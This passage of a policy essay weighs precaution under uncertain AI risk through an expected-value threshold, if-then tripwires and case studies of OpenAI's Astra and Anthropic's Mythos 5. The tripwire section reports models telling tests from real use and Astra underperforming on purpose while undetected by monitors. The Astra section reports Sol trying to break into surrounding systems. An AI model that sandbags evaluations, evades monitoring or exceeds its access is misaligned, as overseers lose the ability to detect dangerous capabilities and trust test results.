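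Casper and colleagues criticise an article by Bommasani and others for asking for more evidence, but the two groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The article sets a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and requiring developers to register a model hardly counts as that. Rules that fall between registration and a ban are harder to judge. A required outside assessment that takes four months delays a release by four months, and if a regulator can reject the assessment, the requirement works like a ban.

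Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that policymakers shouldn't make firm commitments based on speculative risk estimates. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, says that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful" because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

Insurers can price fire cover because they have records of many fires, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to estimate the risk of extinction. Forecasters' track records don't help much either, since forecasts of 0.1% and 3% will look almost equally good if nothing happens. After eight weeks of argument in 2023, the median estimates of a group concerned about the risk and a group of sceptics still differed more than a hundredfold. A government that imposed a costly restriction to reduce the risk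 of extinction would largely be choosing whose guess to believe. The objection is much weaker for attacks that might kill dozens, because trials and real incidents provide some data about those.

### A simple threshold

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that will otherwise happen with probability *p*. On average it pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

p > C / L.

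If a delay costs $500 million and would prevent an attack that does $10 billion of damage, it is worth the cost when the attack is more than 5% likely. For an attack that does $100 billion of damage, the threshold is 0.5%. If the delay has a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the thresholds double to 10% and 1%.

The formula also shows when it is worth paying for more evidence. The forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found that LLMs greatly helped novices. Suppose that a restriction on LLMs would cost $1.5 billion for the year and remove a third of this risk, and that an outbreak counts as a $1 trillion loss. The restriction is then worth its cost if the chance of an outbreak is above 1.5 / (1,000 × ⅓), or 0.45%. Since this threshold lies between the two estimates,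 a trial costing a few million dollars could change whether the $1.5 billion is worth spending. If no likely result would move the estimate across the threshold, waiting for the trial would only delay the decision.

Timing also matters, because the formula leaves out the option of acting later. Waiting may be better, even when *p* is above the threshold, if the evidence is due in a month and the precaution takes a day to put in place. But if the precaution takes two years to build and the evidence will come one year before the danger, a government that waits for the evidence will finish the precaution a year after the danger arrives.

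### Where the threshold fails

The formula gives no answer if reasonable estimates run from 0.01% to 10% and the threshold is 0.5%. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that such uncertainty doesn't justify carrying on as we are. He criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, and that we should therefore "take the plunge". Alexander's counterexample is a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but that wouldn't be a reason to assume we were safe.

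Past frequencies don't support Cowen's argument, because the risk we estimate depends on which events we count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's account, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Ignorance is not evidence of safety, as Alexander says, or of danger. His rule that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability leads to a contradiction. It would give extinction in the 2030s, in the 2040s and in the 2050s a 50% chance each, which adds up to 150%, even though only one of the three can happen. He reached his own estimate of 33% for extinction from AI by thinking about the question, not by applying this rule. It is more useful to look for precautions that are worth their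 cost across most of the plausible range of probabilities. For example, a reporting rule that costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $10 billion loss is worth having if the loss is more than 0.1% likely.

Precautions can also do harm, and *C* in the formula has to include that harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted that limiting the model's hacking abilities will also stop some businesses and agencies from finding their own weaknesses. If attackers can get similar abilities from another model, the limit may hurt defenders more than attackers.

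The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a much worse case. American officials feared that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda, but he had none. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. They also helped to create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later built crude chemical bombs. An estimate of *C* that included only the price of troops and equipment would have been far too low, because it would have left out the deaths and the new terrorist threat.

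Finally, a large enough *L* can justify almost anything. If we value each life at $10 million, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a $1 trillion programme that prevented it would be worth its cost if the probability of that loss were at least about one in 80,000. If we include a hundred trillion people who might live in the future, the threshold falls to about one in a billion, and nobody can tell a risk that small from zero. Someone else could use the same reasoning to demand $1 trillion to speed AI up, by claiming that slowing it down would leave humanity defenceless against an engineered plague.

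This is a good reason to ignore tiny probabilities that nobody can support with evidence, but not a 1% chance of extinction, which isn't tiny. Before taking a precaution against extinction, we should ask for a specific route to disaster and some reason to think the precaution would block it.

### Deciding before the result is in

Some of the argument about burden of proof can take place before anyone knows what a model can do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability (the tripwire), and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. One of the paper's six candidate tripwires is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that would do catastrophic damage.

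Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might appear fairly soon, have a plausible route to harm and need safeguards that are hard to build, such as protecting a model's weights from determined thieves. The threat should also have either a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion. Cheap safeguards don't need a tripwire, because developers can adopt them as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. In principle he applies the same test as the formula: safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. He also considers how people would react to a threat. For example, AI might make fraud much easier, but banks could respond to early cases before the losses became catastrophic.

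Each tripwire needs a limit eval, Karnofsky's term for the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Passing wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous in the real world, but no harder test would be left to run. Karnofsky therefore thinks the developer should arguably treat the danger as a strong possibility and act.

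A developer can accept a tripwire without agreeing that the danger is likely, since the expensive safeguards are required only if the capability appears. But a tripwire works only if the test detects the capability, and detection is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. Most tripwires in use are also voluntary, so a company can rewrite one it finds inconvenient.

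### What developers did when they couldn't rule it out

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest recent example. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company concluded from a few days of internal tests and the views of experts that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

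Acting on "cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer takes precautions until it has shown that the danger is absent. The phrase gives little indication of how likely the danger is, since a company could honestly use it whether it put the chance at 3% or 60%. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for urgency.

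On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

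This is strong evidence if OpenAI has described it accurately, because a working break-in is hard to explain away. But OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. In August the company promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, but the September announcement names no outside body that confirmed the finding. Irregular's outside evaluation supports the finding only in part, because Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in those tests.

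OpenAI's other conclusion, that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release, is harder to check. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has filters and account monitoring to stop such an attacker, so the true chance should be lower.

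In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Still, the August decision looks sensible. The stricter controls delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. If the model had turned out to be below the threshold, that delay would have been most of the harm from the false alarm.

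Biology is less clear. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. Those safeguards may have prevented little at the time, since the laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from models of that generation. But the trial's results came too late to guide those releases, and developers gained practice with safeguards that stronger models may need.

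Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two conclusions are compatible if most of the help is with known weapons. But both are Anthropic's own judgements, and the evidence behind them can be ambiguous. In Anthropic's trial of the earlier Mythos Preview, for example, the model improved biologists' plans without making any of them fully workable. Someone has to decide how close to workable is too close, and outsiders can check that decision only if they can see the plans and how they were graded.

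### Do earlier false alarms count against this one?

People have overestimated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction in other cases besides Iraq. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. When al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, the deaths came from the explosions rather than the chlorine. Islamic State ruled more people than live in New York City but managed to make only low-grade mustard gas. By comparison, a single gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

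This history is good evidence that chemical and biological weapons were hard to make and that attackers had easier ways to kill. It is weaker evidence about the future, because people now warn that AI will remove some of the difficulty. The Aum case counts against the simplest version of that warning, because the cult already had expert advice from its own scientists and still killed far fewer people than it could have. To make a similar group much more dangerous, a model would have to help with whatever those scientists couldn't do.

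Others compare fears about AI with earlier panics about new technology. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel would drive passengers mad, but nobody seems to have made a serious case that trains would end the world. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, physicists examined the idea and agreed that it was baseless. AI researchers haven't agreed that fears about AI are baseless. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug before 1 January 2000, so the lack of disaster that day doesn't show that the warning was false.

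Someone who acts on small probabilities should also expect to be wrong most of the time. If every alarm has a 5% chance of being true, about 19 out of 20 will be false, even if it was right to act on each of them. That many false alarms are acceptable when the response is to wait outside for ten minutes, but not when it is to invade a country.

False alarms should, however, change how much we trust the people who raise them. Suppose we think a threat has a 5% chance of being real, and an official then warns about it. If the official would give the warning 90% of the time when such a threat is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, our estimate should rise to about 49%. If the official would give it 60% of the time when there is no threat, instead of 5%, our estimate should rise only to about 7%. The heads of AI companies know more about the models than politicians do, and some people find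 the current warnings more believable because they come from these executives, but the executives also gain when customers think the models are powerful. A poor record of warnings is a reason to give less weight to a warning made without evidence, but not to the result of a laboratory trial or a demonstrated break-in.

Writing about Pearl Harbor in 1962, the economist Thomas Schelling described "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". American officials made this mistake before the September 11 attacks, then overreacted to a different threat afterwards. Precautions adopted after a fright can also outlast the reasons for them. A developer or government that restricts a model because it can't rule out a danger should therefore say which test result would lift the restriction and when someone will run the test.
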